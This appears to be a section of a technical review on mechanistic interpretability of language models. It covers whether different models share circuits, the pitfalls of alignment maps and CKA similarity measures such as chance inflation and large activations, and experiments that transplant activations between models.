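Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 for indirect object identification. They treat the model as a graph in which an edge connects two components if one reads the other's output. GPT-2 has about 32,500 of these edges. Their method uses gradient descent to find a small set of edges that performs the task while all the others carry zero. After finding one set, $R$, they search again with an extra penalty for reusing its edges. The new search minimises

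$$F+aS+bC+cO_R,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fixed weights. $F$ is low when the set behaves correctly on the task, and $S$ is low when it has few edges. $C$ is low when the rest of the model can't do the task without the set. $O_R$ grows with the number of edges that the set takes from $R$.

The first set had 1,158 edges and the second had 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either set. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is larger than chance, but more than 90% of the edges in each set are missing from the other. As Chen and colleagues extended the search to 20 sets, the number of edges common to all of them kept falling. One set had only three edges, and the search still found good sets when they excluded any one of the three.

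Chen and colleagues argue that, unlike GPT-2's backup heads, which take over after an ablation, these subgraphs coexist while the model runs normally.

One of their measurements makes me doubt this. When they removed the first set of edges and left everything else in place, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. The remaining edges included 93% of the second set, which should have kept working if it were an independent circuit in the normal model. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to it, or it works only when the search has switched off other edges that interfere with it. Choosing which of 32,500 edges to keep is also a kind of training, so the search could build a working subgraph that the full model never relies on. Running the same search on a model with random weights would show how much the search can build by itself.

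### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

The other half of the sceptical argument is that a match between two models may mean little. Suppose a researcher thinks two models solve indirect object identification by recording the order of the names. In "Mary and John ... John gave a drink to", the order is ABB and the answer is A. If "Mary" is the giver, the order is ABA and the answer is B. To test this on one model, the researcher fits an alignment map, which here connects the model's activations to the variables of an algorithm instead of to another model. The researcher uses the map to replace the "order" variable with its value from another prompt, converts the result back into activations, and runs the rest of the model. The score is the share of cases in which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

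Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
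- The network has room to place the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The argument depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Since the activations identify the input, an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. It can compute the value of any variable from the input and, after the swap, produce activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. The map then does the computing, so the test provides no information about the network.

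The problem goes further in practice than in the theorem. Sutter and colleagues tested the name-order algorithm on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using a reversible neural network as the map. The map matched the algorithm perfectly to models with random weights at every size, although those models cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. A linear map came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's accuracy.

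If a flexible map shows that GPT-2 and Pythia both fit an algorithm, the same kind of map might show the same for two untrained models. Testing on new material can help expose this problem. The flexible map failed when the test prompts used names that had not appeared in training. Linear maps are safer, but they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be.

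### Circuits that change with the prompts

Even with a fixed tracing method, the circuit depends on the prompts. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 versions of four tasks, varying details such as the number of people in a sentence or the order of their names. They traced a circuit for each version in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, keeping the top 5% of edges. For 136 pairs of versions, they then checked whether each version's circuit also worked on the other version. Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

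| Result | Pairs | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits work on the other version | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one does | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither does | 7 | 0.45 |

Two random sets each containing 5% of the edges would overlap by about 0.03, so all these circuits have a lot in common. But within a single model, almost half of the combined edges in a typical pair of circuits for the same task appear in only one of the two.

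Some of the differences affect behaviour. One task lists eight objects in eight boxes and asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's preference for the right answer on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. According to the study, failures like this are evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for different examples of the same task.

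A circuit can also be a blend of the circuits for different tasks. When the researchers mixed addition problems with the box task, they found one circuit in Llama that recovered 92% of the behaviour on addition and 70% on boxes. The circuit found with addition problems alone scored −17% on boxes, and the one found with the box task alone scored 12% on addition. Two groups using different mixtures of prompts could therefore report different circuits even if their models were identical.

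Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) made a narrower change and reached a different conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. In their main task, copying, the model should predict "D" after "A B C D ... A B C". They kept the task fixed and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

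Circuits from different bands had different edges, and circuits for rare tokens were larger. Repeated extractions from the same band differed too. But edges found in only one band also helped on the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

This can happen because the tracing method removes edges one at a time and discards each edge whose removal barely changes the output. If two edges carry the same signal, the model can lose either one but not both. The method discards whichever it tests first and keeps the other, so a tiny difference in the prompts can change which edge ends up in the circuit.

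A null result like this is convincing only if the method could have found a real difference. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components in six of the trained models, and the method detected the difference in all six.

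The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because asking about the eighth box instead of the first changes the model's task more than replacing common words with rare ones does. Both suggest that overlap is a poor measure of whether two circuits do the same thing. In the table, pairs that work in both directions overlap no more than pairs that work in only one. A better test is to run each circuit on the other's prompts, but this is possible only within one model, since an edge in GPT-2 has no counterpart in Llama until someone decides which heads correspond.

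### Separate groups of neurons with the same effect

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for alternatives among individual neurons. Each question takes two steps, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to its capital. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone. Replacing all 12 made the model prefer the first step's answer ("France") to the final answer ("Paris") on 28 of 32 questions across Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, while replacing 12 random neurons never did.

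Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the preference on 3 of 10 questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. (These counts rely on the logits. Yavuz did not check the text that the models would generate with each separate subset.)

A simpler explanation for this result than the sceptics' is that the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose the logit for "Paris" is 2 higher than the logit for "France", and each of the 12 neurons shifts the difference by 0.5 towards "France". Any five neurons are enough to flip the answer, so many pairs of non-overlapping groups can do it. If the difference is 4 logits, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine out of 12 must overlap. In both cases all 12 neurons contribute to a single sum, and the number of alternative groups depends on how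 far that sum has to move.

Separate subsets existed for 13 of 15 questions when the initial preference was below 4 logits, and for 4 of 13 when it was above. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the exact split isn't reliable. Still, the results suggest that the gap between Qwen and Gemma could come from how strong each model's initial preferences were on its questions, rather than from how the two families organise their neurons.

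Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can affect a model's answer without carrying information specific to the question. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital by 27%. Replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals made almost no difference, because the neurons had nearly the same values on every question. Finding a matching group in another model would therefore not show how either model recalls capitals.

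### Comparing sets of circuits instead of single circuits

If every model has many circuits for a task, one response is to compare the whole sets of circuits. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call any model that carries out an algorithm an implementation of it. Two algorithms are equivalent if they have the same implementations. Two models then count as equivalent if nobody can tell the implementations of one model's algorithm from those of the other's. Testing this doesn't require knowing what either algorithm is.

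Nobody can list all the implementations, so they estimate the answer from samples with an algorithm called Congruity. It takes two models and a number of rounds, $n$, and runs as follows:

1. Set a running total $s$ to 0.
2. Repeat steps 3 to 6 $n$ times.
3. Make two implementations of the first model, $h_1$ and $h_1^\star$, by altering parts that don't matter for the task.
4. Make two implementations of the second model, $h_2$ and $h_2^\star$, in the same way.
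5. Add 1 to $s$ if the activations of $h_1$ are at least as close to those of $h_1^\star$ as to those of $h_2$. Otherwise add 0.
6. Add 1 to $s$ if the activations of $h_2$ are at least as close to those of $h_2^\star$ as to those of $h_1$. Otherwise add 0.
7. Return $1-\left|s/n-1\right|$.

If the two sets are the same, $h_1$ is as likely to be closer to $h_1^\star$ as to $h_2$. Steps 5 and 6 then each add 1 about half the time, so $s$ is about $n$ and the score is about 1. If implementations of the same model are always closer to each other, $s$ is $2n$ and the score is 0.

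Steps 5 and 6 use a subroutine that runs the three models on the same prompts, collects their activations and compares two distances. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ contain two models' activations from all layers, the distance between them is

$$d=\max\Big(\min_{\lVert A\rVert\le 1}\lVert AH_1-H_2\rVert,\ \min_{\lVert B\rVert\le 1}\lVert H_1-BH_2\rVert\Big),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are linear maps that can't lengthen any vector. Two models that are exact rotations of each other are at distance 0, so a mere change of coordinates does not count as a difference.

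Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on transformers whose algorithms they already knew. They wrote six algorithms by hand for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each algorithm into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it, with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. Variants of the same algorithm scored high. The four sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 as a group, and comparisons between sorting and counting averaged 0.01. The score therefore distinguished the algorithms and reflected how closely they were related.

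They then applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, with ten implementations of each model and 200 sentences. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier circuit tracing, which found one circuit across GPT-2 sizes and a different one across Pythia sizes. The exceptions were Pythia-160M with GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 Small, which scored higher than expected.

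### Does Congruity answer the sceptics?

To make implementations, a researcher has to know which parts of a model don't matter, which seems to require finding the circuit first. Sun and Toneva answer that it is enough to find parts the model can lose one at a time, which takes much less work than finding a minimal circuit. But this doesn't address uniqueness, because if Chen and colleagues are right, many parts outside one valid circuit belong to another.

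The implementations of GPT-2 and Pythia were also very limited. Each was the original model with the outputs of its unused attention heads replaced by their outputs on a prompt with the names swapped, so all the implementations of a model had the same weights. The hand-built test used far more varied implementations, but the researchers had trained every variant to respond to interventions as the original transformer did, which makes similar activations more likely. Nobody trained GPT-2 and Pythia to match in this way. Two Pythia models trained from different random seeds would be a more realistic pair of implementations.

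The linear distance raises a different worry because it responds to any difference in activations, even one unrelated to the task. GPT-2 and Pythia had different training data and tokenizers, and either difference could lower the score. Another of Sun and Toneva's results suggests that using the same model on both sides of the comparison raises it. When they compared GPT-2 predicting ordinary text with GPT-2 labelling words by part of speech, the score was 0.48, well above the 0.13 for GPT-2 and Pythia doing the same task, though the two experiments collected activations in different ways. A useful check would be to find a task that both families can be shown to solve in the same way and see whether the linear distance gives them a high score.

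Sun and Toneva chose a linear measure because many features seem to lie along directions in activation space, and they note that a more flexible measure would also fit their framework. But a flexible enough map could make any two models look alike, which is the problem Sutter and colleagues identified.

The formula can also give a perfect score to two sets of implementations that are easy to tell apart. Suppose one model's implementations are tightly clustered and the other's are scattered widely around them. Step 5 always adds 1, because members of the cluster are closest to each other. Step 6 always adds 0, because each scattered implementation is closer to the cluster than to another scattered one. The total is $n$, so the score is 1. Reporting the two steps separately would reveal the problem.

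Whether two models share a circuit also depends on the level of detail at which a researcher describes them. Sun and Toneva prove that if any level is allowed, any two models with the same outputs count as equivalent, because both can be described as a single step from input to output. In Congruity, the researcher sets the level by choosing which parts to alter. The method can therefore test whether two models share a circuit only at that level, not in general.

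### When a difference between models counts

Despite these problems, Congruity has the right kind of comparison built in. It asks whether two models differ by more than two versions of the same model do. The same rule can apply to any measure of difference $D$. If $A$ and $A'$ are circuits from one model, and $B$ and $B'$ are circuits from another, then a difference between the models counts only if

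$$D(A,B)>\max\big(D(A,A'),\,D(B,B')\big)$$

by more than the measurement error. The circuits $A$ and $A'$ should come from repeated extractions and from different versions of the task, since both change the result. If the claim is about families, they should also come from different seeds.

Xu found that removing previous-token heads lowered Pythia's accuracy by 82 points and raised OLMo's by 6, a gap of 88 points. Some of that gap could come from the choice of prompts, so we need to know how much the effect varies within Pythia when the sentence has three people instead of two, or when the names come in a different order. A variation of 20 points would be too small to explain the gap, but one of 80 points could explain most of it.

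If a difference between two models fails this test, the models may still differ, because a noisy measure can miss a real difference. That is why the positive control by Makou and colleagues matters. A researcher who finds no difference between two models should also show that the same method detects a difference between models known to solve the task differently.

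## How much similarity remains after chance baselines

Noise can hide a real difference between two models, but a measure can also show similarity between models that have nothing in common. False similarity matters because much of the case for universality depends on reports that activations look alike across models.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) is the best-known proposal that neural networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from images or text. As vision and language models got larger, their representations became more similar in which items were close together. Such convergence among language models would be some reason to expect them to share circuits too.

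### High scores from unrelated data

In the tables of inner products that CKA compares, a prompt's product with itself is large in every model. If the activations have many more dimensions than there are prompts, the inner products between different prompts are small by comparison, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. Both tables then have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so they match. For two tables of independent random numbers with $n$ prompts and $d$ dimensions of equal variance, the score is roughly

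$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 200 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, unrelated random activations would have a CKA of about 0.95 by chance. Real activations usually vary mostly along fewer directions, so the inflation is smaller. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) notes that one method for detecting copied models computes CKA from just 200 prompts. Debiased CKA largely corrects this inflation, mainly by leaving out the diagonal entries, which compare each prompt with itself.

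Researchers often report only the best-matching pair of layers, which inflates scores further. A model with 32 layers and one with 42 have 1,344 pairs, and the highest of 1,344 chance scores will be well above their average. Deeper models have more pairs to search, so they tend to look more alike.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for both effects with permutations. The researchers shuffle the order of the inputs in one model, so that each input is paired with an unrelated one in the other model. They use the same shuffle for every layer, find the best pair of layers again, and repeat this many times. If $\tau$ is the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

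$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

For example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if $\tau$ is 0.5, and 0 if $\tau$ is 0.6 or more.

### What disappeared and what survived

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with captions. Before calibration, the CKA between the two models had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Calibration reduced this to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mutual nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85, because there was little chance similarity to remove. Two unrelated models would share only about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours.

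After correcting for chance, most of the evidence for convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the evidence for convergence in neighbourhoods survived. These correlations measure whether similarity increases with ability, and two models can be similar even if it doesn't.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important distinction is between which items are related and how far apart they are, rather than between local and global structure. Nearest-neighbour scores and CKA differ in scale, but also in that only CKA uses exact distances. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. It finds the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network for each model, then counts how many links the two models share. This overlap also tended to grow with model ability after calibration.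 Agreement weakened at both local and global scales when the linked items also had to be similar distances apart in both models. Vision and language models seem to match more closely in which items are related than in how far apart those items are.

Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In a set of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car might just be some other vehicle. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set to 15 million items in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the agreement score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

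Comparing two language models is easier, because both read the same text. Koepke and colleagues found that six language models from different families ranked the distances between captions in the same image category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compared language model families using debiased CKA and a nearest-neighbour score corrected for chance, and both measures gave the same ordering of agreement between families.

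### A few very large activations

Some models have a few activations that are far larger than the rest. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model. In layers with such large activations, one or two directions can account for most of the variance.

Suppose one prompt out of 100 produces a huge activation in two models. That prompt dominates both tables of inner products, so CKA will be close to 1 even if the other 99 are arranged differently in the two models. If only one of the models has the huge activation, CKA can be close to 0 even if the other 99 are arranged similarly. A nearest-neighbour score is less affected because it depends on ranks and counts each prompt equally.

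Ranks don't help if one axis dominates the distances between prompts. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five "rogue" dimensions accounted for most of the variation in similarity within transformer language models. Removing a single dimension often completely changed which tokens were most similar, yet these dimensions did not drive the models' behaviour. The paper recommends putting the dimensions on a common scale before measuring similarity. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) instead drops the five dimensions with the highest variance before computing CKA.

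### Agreement that comes from shared words

Two models given the same sentence receive nearly the same input, so both could represent two prompts as similar just because the prompts share words. A shuffled baseline doesn't correct for this, because shuffling breaks the match between the words as well as the match between anything the models compute from them.

Untrained networks can score higher on similarity measures than trained ones. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 models on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.61 between trained models and 0.86 between versions with random weights. Much of the 0.86 could be bias from the small sample, since random numbers in 3,072 dimensions would score about 0.79 on 800 problems. But the untrained networks also shared more nearest neighbours than the trained ones (59% compared with 44%), on a measure where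 chance is below 1%. Untrained networks can agree because random layers tend to keep prompts with similar wording close together.

Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less similar. Training may instead replace similarity in wording with similarity in meaning. The models' similarity scores could then fall even though the models share more of what they have learned.

A better test uses inputs that mean the same thing but have few words in common. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) checked whether a model places a sentence closer to its paraphrase or to a different sentence that reuses its words. The paraphrase was reliably closer only in later layers. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) ran a control with near-synonymous inputs that looked different. It found no significant similarity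 in the middle layers of Qwen2, FLAN-T5 or Phi-3, but did find some in the last layers of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5.

In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared 24 models on 2,048 English web texts by finding each text's ten nearest neighbours at every layer. In every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths agreed more than other layers. For one text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B agreed on seven of the ten neighbours, when chance would give almost none. Many of these neighbours ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so the agreement may have come from a superficial feature. Layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model agreed on six quite different neighbours, which had no obvious feature in common.

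When the inputs were random strings of characters, early and late layers still agreed across models, mostly by grouping strings with the same last few characters, but the match between layers at similar depths disappeared. Wolfram and Schein also gave English book passages to one model and German translations to the other. Agreement was much weaker, but some of the match by depth remained, especially in the middle layers, and shared words can't easily explain it. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* uses a similar control, comparing translated sentences in matched and shuffled order.

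### Debiased comparisons across families

A small comparison posted on a forum in 2026 used debiased CKA on six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The researcher ran 10,000 texts through each model and compared nine layers of one model with nine of another.

| Models | Average over 81 layer pairs | Best layer pair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and Pythia 1.4B | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3B and Pythia 2.8B | 0.05 | 0.18 |
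| Llama 3B and Gemma 2B | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 2B and Qwen 1.5B | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Llama 1B and Llama 3B | 0.61 | 0.91 |

None of 500 shuffles gave a score as high as the real ones, so the similarity between families, though weak, was not due to chance. The averages are low partly because they include comparisons between layers at mismatched depths, such as an early layer of one model and a late layer of another.

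The gap between the last row and the others probably exaggerates how much families differ. Both Llama models descend from the same 8B model, and their best match was at the first layer, where a shared tokenizer gives them similar inputs. Two independently trained models from one family would be a fairer comparison. Debiasing also doesn't remove the effect of very large activations, which could have lowered the scores between families. This is small-scale evidence, with only one same-family pair and no model above 3 billion parameters.

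### Five models in one shared space

Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, got much higher numbers by fitting rotations. They used four transformers from different organisations (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pythia-1.4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-1B) and Mamba-1.4B, a state-space model without attention. They ran the models on two sets of 200 short texts and averaged each model's activations over the tokens in each text.

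Because the models have different widths, the researchers first reduced each model's activations to the 100 directions with the most variance. They then fitted one rotation or reflection per model to bring all five as close as possible to their common average. To test the alignment, they took a new text's activation from one model and looked for the nearest of 32 activations from another. At the final layer, this found the same text 91% of the time on one set and 93% on the other, compared with 3% for guessing. Unrestricted linear maps between pairs of models reached only 82% and 85%, probably because they had too many parameters to fit from 128 texts.

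In the middle layers, the rotations found the right text only 26% to 40% of the time, compared with 56% to 67% for the linear maps, so a rotation seems too restrictive there. Very large activations may partly explain this, since two directions held at least 98% of the variance in the transformers' middle layers. The space also did poorly on mathematical expressions, finding 30% of them among ten candidates, compared with 90% of commands and 90% of lists, though each test had only ten items.

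The same procedure scored 99% at the embedding layer, before the models had done any processing. Gabriel and colleagues attribute this to shared words and don't count it as evidence. But it shows that shared words are enough to pass the test, so the final-layer result doesn't establish that the models process text similarly. Two other results suggest that shared words don't fully explain the final-layer similarity. Agreement between the models' distances fell in the middle layers and rose again at the end, and neither text length nor word rarity explained the agreement. However, models that make similar predictions should look similar near the output whatever circuits they use, as with Schiffman's late axes for grammatical number. Matching each text with a paraphrase or a translation would be a harder test.

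### One feature dictionary for four models

A shared space could match whole texts without matching the individual features that circuits use. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one sparse autoencoder on four models of about 1 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The four models share the same list of features, but each has its own encoder and decoder.

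The method first cuts the text into pieces that end at the same place under all four tokenizers. Each model's encoder scores every feature for a piece of text. The method then adds up the normalised scores across models and keeps the same top features for all of them. Each decoder learns to rebuild its model's activation both from that model's scores and from the other models' scores. Half the time, the method selects features using only one model's scores, so that the dictionary also works with a single model.

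The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. When 128 features were selected separately for each model on a piece of text, an average of 59 were common to all four models. That overlap is far above chance, but training encouraged it. A more independent test is to freeze the dictionary and add a model not used to build it. For models added this way, the frozen dictionary explained about 97% to 101% as much variance as their own dedicated dictionaries did, although their new encoders still learned from the features selected for the original models.

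Ognev and colleagues then wrote descriptions of the features and scored how well each description fits the text that activates the feature. These scores had correlations of about 0.9 between models. The correlations were only 0.37 to 0.46 for scores of whether changing a feature pushes the model's output towards the concept described, and 0.48 for a separate score of each feature's effect on the output. So a feature can respond to the same text in two models but affect their outputs differently.

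The size of this gap is uncertain because the causal scores may be noisier. Scoring the same features twice in one model would show how high the correlation could be. If that repeat correlation were 0.5, then 0.46 between models would be nearly as high as possible, but if it were 0.95, the models would be using many of the features differently.

### What the remaining similarity says about circuits

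If two models' whole residual streams were rotated copies of each other, the debiased CKA between corresponding layers would be 1. A best score of about 0.2 is therefore evidence against rotated copies in the small models in the forum comparison, but not against a shared circuit, which may use only a small part of the stream. If two models shared a ten-dimensional core that held 1% of the variance, and the rest was unrelated and spread evenly over 100 directions, CKA would be about 0.001. If they instead shared everything except the core, it would be about 0.999. Schiffman's cores could therefore be alike or different whether the models' CKA is low or high.

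The match between layers at similar depths gives some support to the view that different model families represent text in a similar sequence of stages. But it doesn't show how much each stage matters for a task, or whether one stage causes the next.

Similarity between two models' activations can still limit the extra error from connecting the early part of one model to the later part of the other with a fitted linear map. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) prove this in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, assuming that the later part doesn't amplify small changes in its input too much. The bound concerns how well the second model can use the first model's activations, not how the first model computed them.

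All these measures are correlational, so they also can't show whether a model uses the information it shares with another. Usama and Chang tested one case. They trained a classifier on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to other models. It was right about those models 66% of the time, compared with 63% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that carried this information changed only 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in a larger one. However, a model has no obvious need to represent whether its answer will be correct in order to produce it. A fairer test would remove information that the task requires, such as which name a sentence repeats.

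## What happened when activations were moved between models

A transplant tests whether one model can use another's internal states. For example, a researcher can give a German model a prompt about the capital of Italy and replace the model's state for "Italy" with an English model's state for "France". If the answer then shifts from Rome towards Paris, the German model has used information from the English one. Schiffman's work with carried operators did not test this.

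### The procedure

A transplant takes five steps:

1. Fit an alignment map $f$ from the first model's activations to the second's, using text unrelated to the test.
2. Run the first model (the donor) on a prompt and record its state $h_A$ at a chosen layer and token.
3. Run the second model (the receiver) on its own prompt as far as a chosen layer.
4. Insert the mapped state $f(h_A)$ at a chosen token.
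5. Let the receiver's remaining layers finish, and score the output.

There are three ways to do the fourth step:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{replacement:}\quad & h_B\leftarrow f(h_A)\\
\text{blending:}\quad & h_B\leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h_B+\alpha f(h_A)\\
\text{addition:}\quad & h_B\leftarrow h_B+\alpha f(h_A)
\end{aligned}
$$

Replacement is the harshest test because it overwrites the receiving model's own state at that point. Addition keeps that state and shifts it by an amount that depends on $\alpha$.

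The score has to be compared with the results of several other patches. Inserting the donor's state without the map tests whether the map matters. Inserting noise, or the mapped state from a different prompt, tests whether any disturbance would have the same effect. The within-model ceiling is the effect of the same patch when the state comes from the receiver itself. If that effect is small, the patch is too weak for a failed transplant to be evidence about how the two models compare.

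### English states in models of other languages

Zhou and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment with the French and Italian capitals. They used Goldfish models, each trained on text in a single language. The models share a 12-layer, 125-million-parameter architecture but have separate vocabularies and training texts. For each layer, they fitted one rotation on several thousand pairs of translated sentences, representing each sentence by a weighted average of its token states.

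At the last layer, the rotation matched a sentence to its translation 89% of the time, compared with 81% for an affine map (a linear map plus a constant offset) and 0.2% with no map. At layer 8, the error left after the rotation was still 79% to 93% as large as the target states, but most of it lay outside the directions in which the target model's states vary most.

The transplants used 30 countries, which gives 870 ordered pairs. For each pair, the researchers recorded the English model's states at the last token of one country's name, rotated them, and used them to replace the receiving model's states for the other country at every layer from a chosen start layer to the last. The receiving model's states for the rest of the prompt were its own, so the new information could affect the answer only through attention heads that read from the country's position.

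A trial counted as a success if the donor country's capital became more likely. The rotated states succeeded in 66% to 85% of trials across French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese receivers. This was almost as often as the receivers' own states, which set the within-model ceiling at 76% to 98%. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English activations scored close to 50%, and unrotated English states scored clearly below that, so the rotation made a large difference.

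The score is lenient, though. Suppose the German model gives Rome a probability of 60% and Paris 0.1%. A transplant that raises Paris to 0.2% and leaves Rome at 60% counts as a success. Zhou and colleagues describe the German result as flipping the prediction in 85% of cases, but a case can count even if the model's answer stays the same. They dropped the affine map because it raised the probabilities of both capitals, and often raised the receiver's original answer more. Checking which capital's probability rose more would be a better headline score for the rotation too.

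They also chose the start layer separately for each language, favouring layers where the rotation did well, so the figures are somewhat too high. For English to German, they also ran a test with the start layer fixed at 2, using the same rotations for seven kinds of fact.

| Fact | Pairs | German model's own state | Rotated English state | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country → capital | 870 | 98% | 80% | 49% |
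| City → country | 870 | 96% | 75% | 43% |
| Country → continent | 398 | 88% | 53% | 5% |
| Landmark → city | 450 | 77% | 61% | 39% |
| Work → author | 132 | 55% | 47% | 17% |
| Work → composer | 56 | 75% | 79% | 64% |
| Invention → inventor | 56 | 55% | 70% | 39% |

With the start layer fixed, the score for capitals fell only from 85% to 80%. Noise scored anywhere from 5% to 64% in the table, so 50% isn't a reliable chance level. The rotated states scored higher than noise on all seven kinds of fact, and clearly higher on the four largest sets. On two of the smallest sets they also scored higher than the German model's own states, but with 56 pairs the difference is within sampling error.

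The experiment lacks a harder control, such as a rotated state for a third country like Spain. The noise contained no country, and as Zhou and colleagues define it, they left it in the English model's coordinates. If "Spain" raised the probability of Paris as often as "France" did, the receiver would be responding to the presence of a country, regardless of which one.

These transplants were between models that differed in language, tokenizer and training text, but not in architecture. Zhou and colleagues also studied models of about a billion parameters from five research groups, but compared them only by CKA.

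### A failure between two sizes of Pythia

In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) used two models that should be easier to connect: Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which share a tokenizer and a basic design but differ in size. Both models received the same passage and a question that takes several steps to answer. Zhang and Xin recorded the smaller model's states two-thirds of the way through its layers, applied a linear map to them, and inserted the results at the same relative depth in the larger model. They counted a response as correct if it contained the right answer as a whole word or phrase.

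The transplants failed on the 396 test questions, even though the mapped states closely matched the receiver's own. Their average cosine similarity was 0.97 once each state was scaled to length 1.

| What the receiver got | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing inserted | 8.8% |
| Its own states, reinserted | 8.8% |
| Mapped states, added at a strength of 0.01 | 9.3% |
| Mapped states, blended in at a strength of 0.30 | 4.9% |
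| Mapped states as replacements | 0.3% |
| The same, scaled to the receiver's usual length | 0.8% |
| Mapped states from the wrong question | 0.6% |
| Random vectors of the usual length | 0.0% |
| Zeros | 0.3% |

One cause of the failure was the length of the mapped vectors. Zhang and Xin had trained the map on states scaled to length 1, so the vectors it produced were about 80 times shorter than the receiver's own states. Later layers normalise the stream before reading it, so they can still read a short vector, but they then add outputs of ordinary size that swamp it. Correcting the length restored hardly any correct answers, so the directions of the mapped states must also have been wrong in some way that mattered.

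A map can make such an error and still reach a cosine of 0.97. If all of a model's states share a large common component, a map that always returned the average state would score well. The part that distinguishes one question from another could be small and badly mapped. The results fit this explanation, since mapped states from the right question did about as well as mapped states from the wrong one.

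The addition result is less informative. At a strength of 0.01, the vector was at most about 1% as long as the state it was added to, so it was unlikely to help or harm.

The low baseline also limits what the experiment can show. An accuracy of 8.8% is 35 correct answers, and replacement left one to three. That drop is real, but the receiver could barely do the task before replacement. It had also processed the passage itself, so the smaller model's states could add little information. The experiment tests whether the receiver can still do the task with another model's states, whereas Zhou and colleagues tested whether a state from another model can change one fact.

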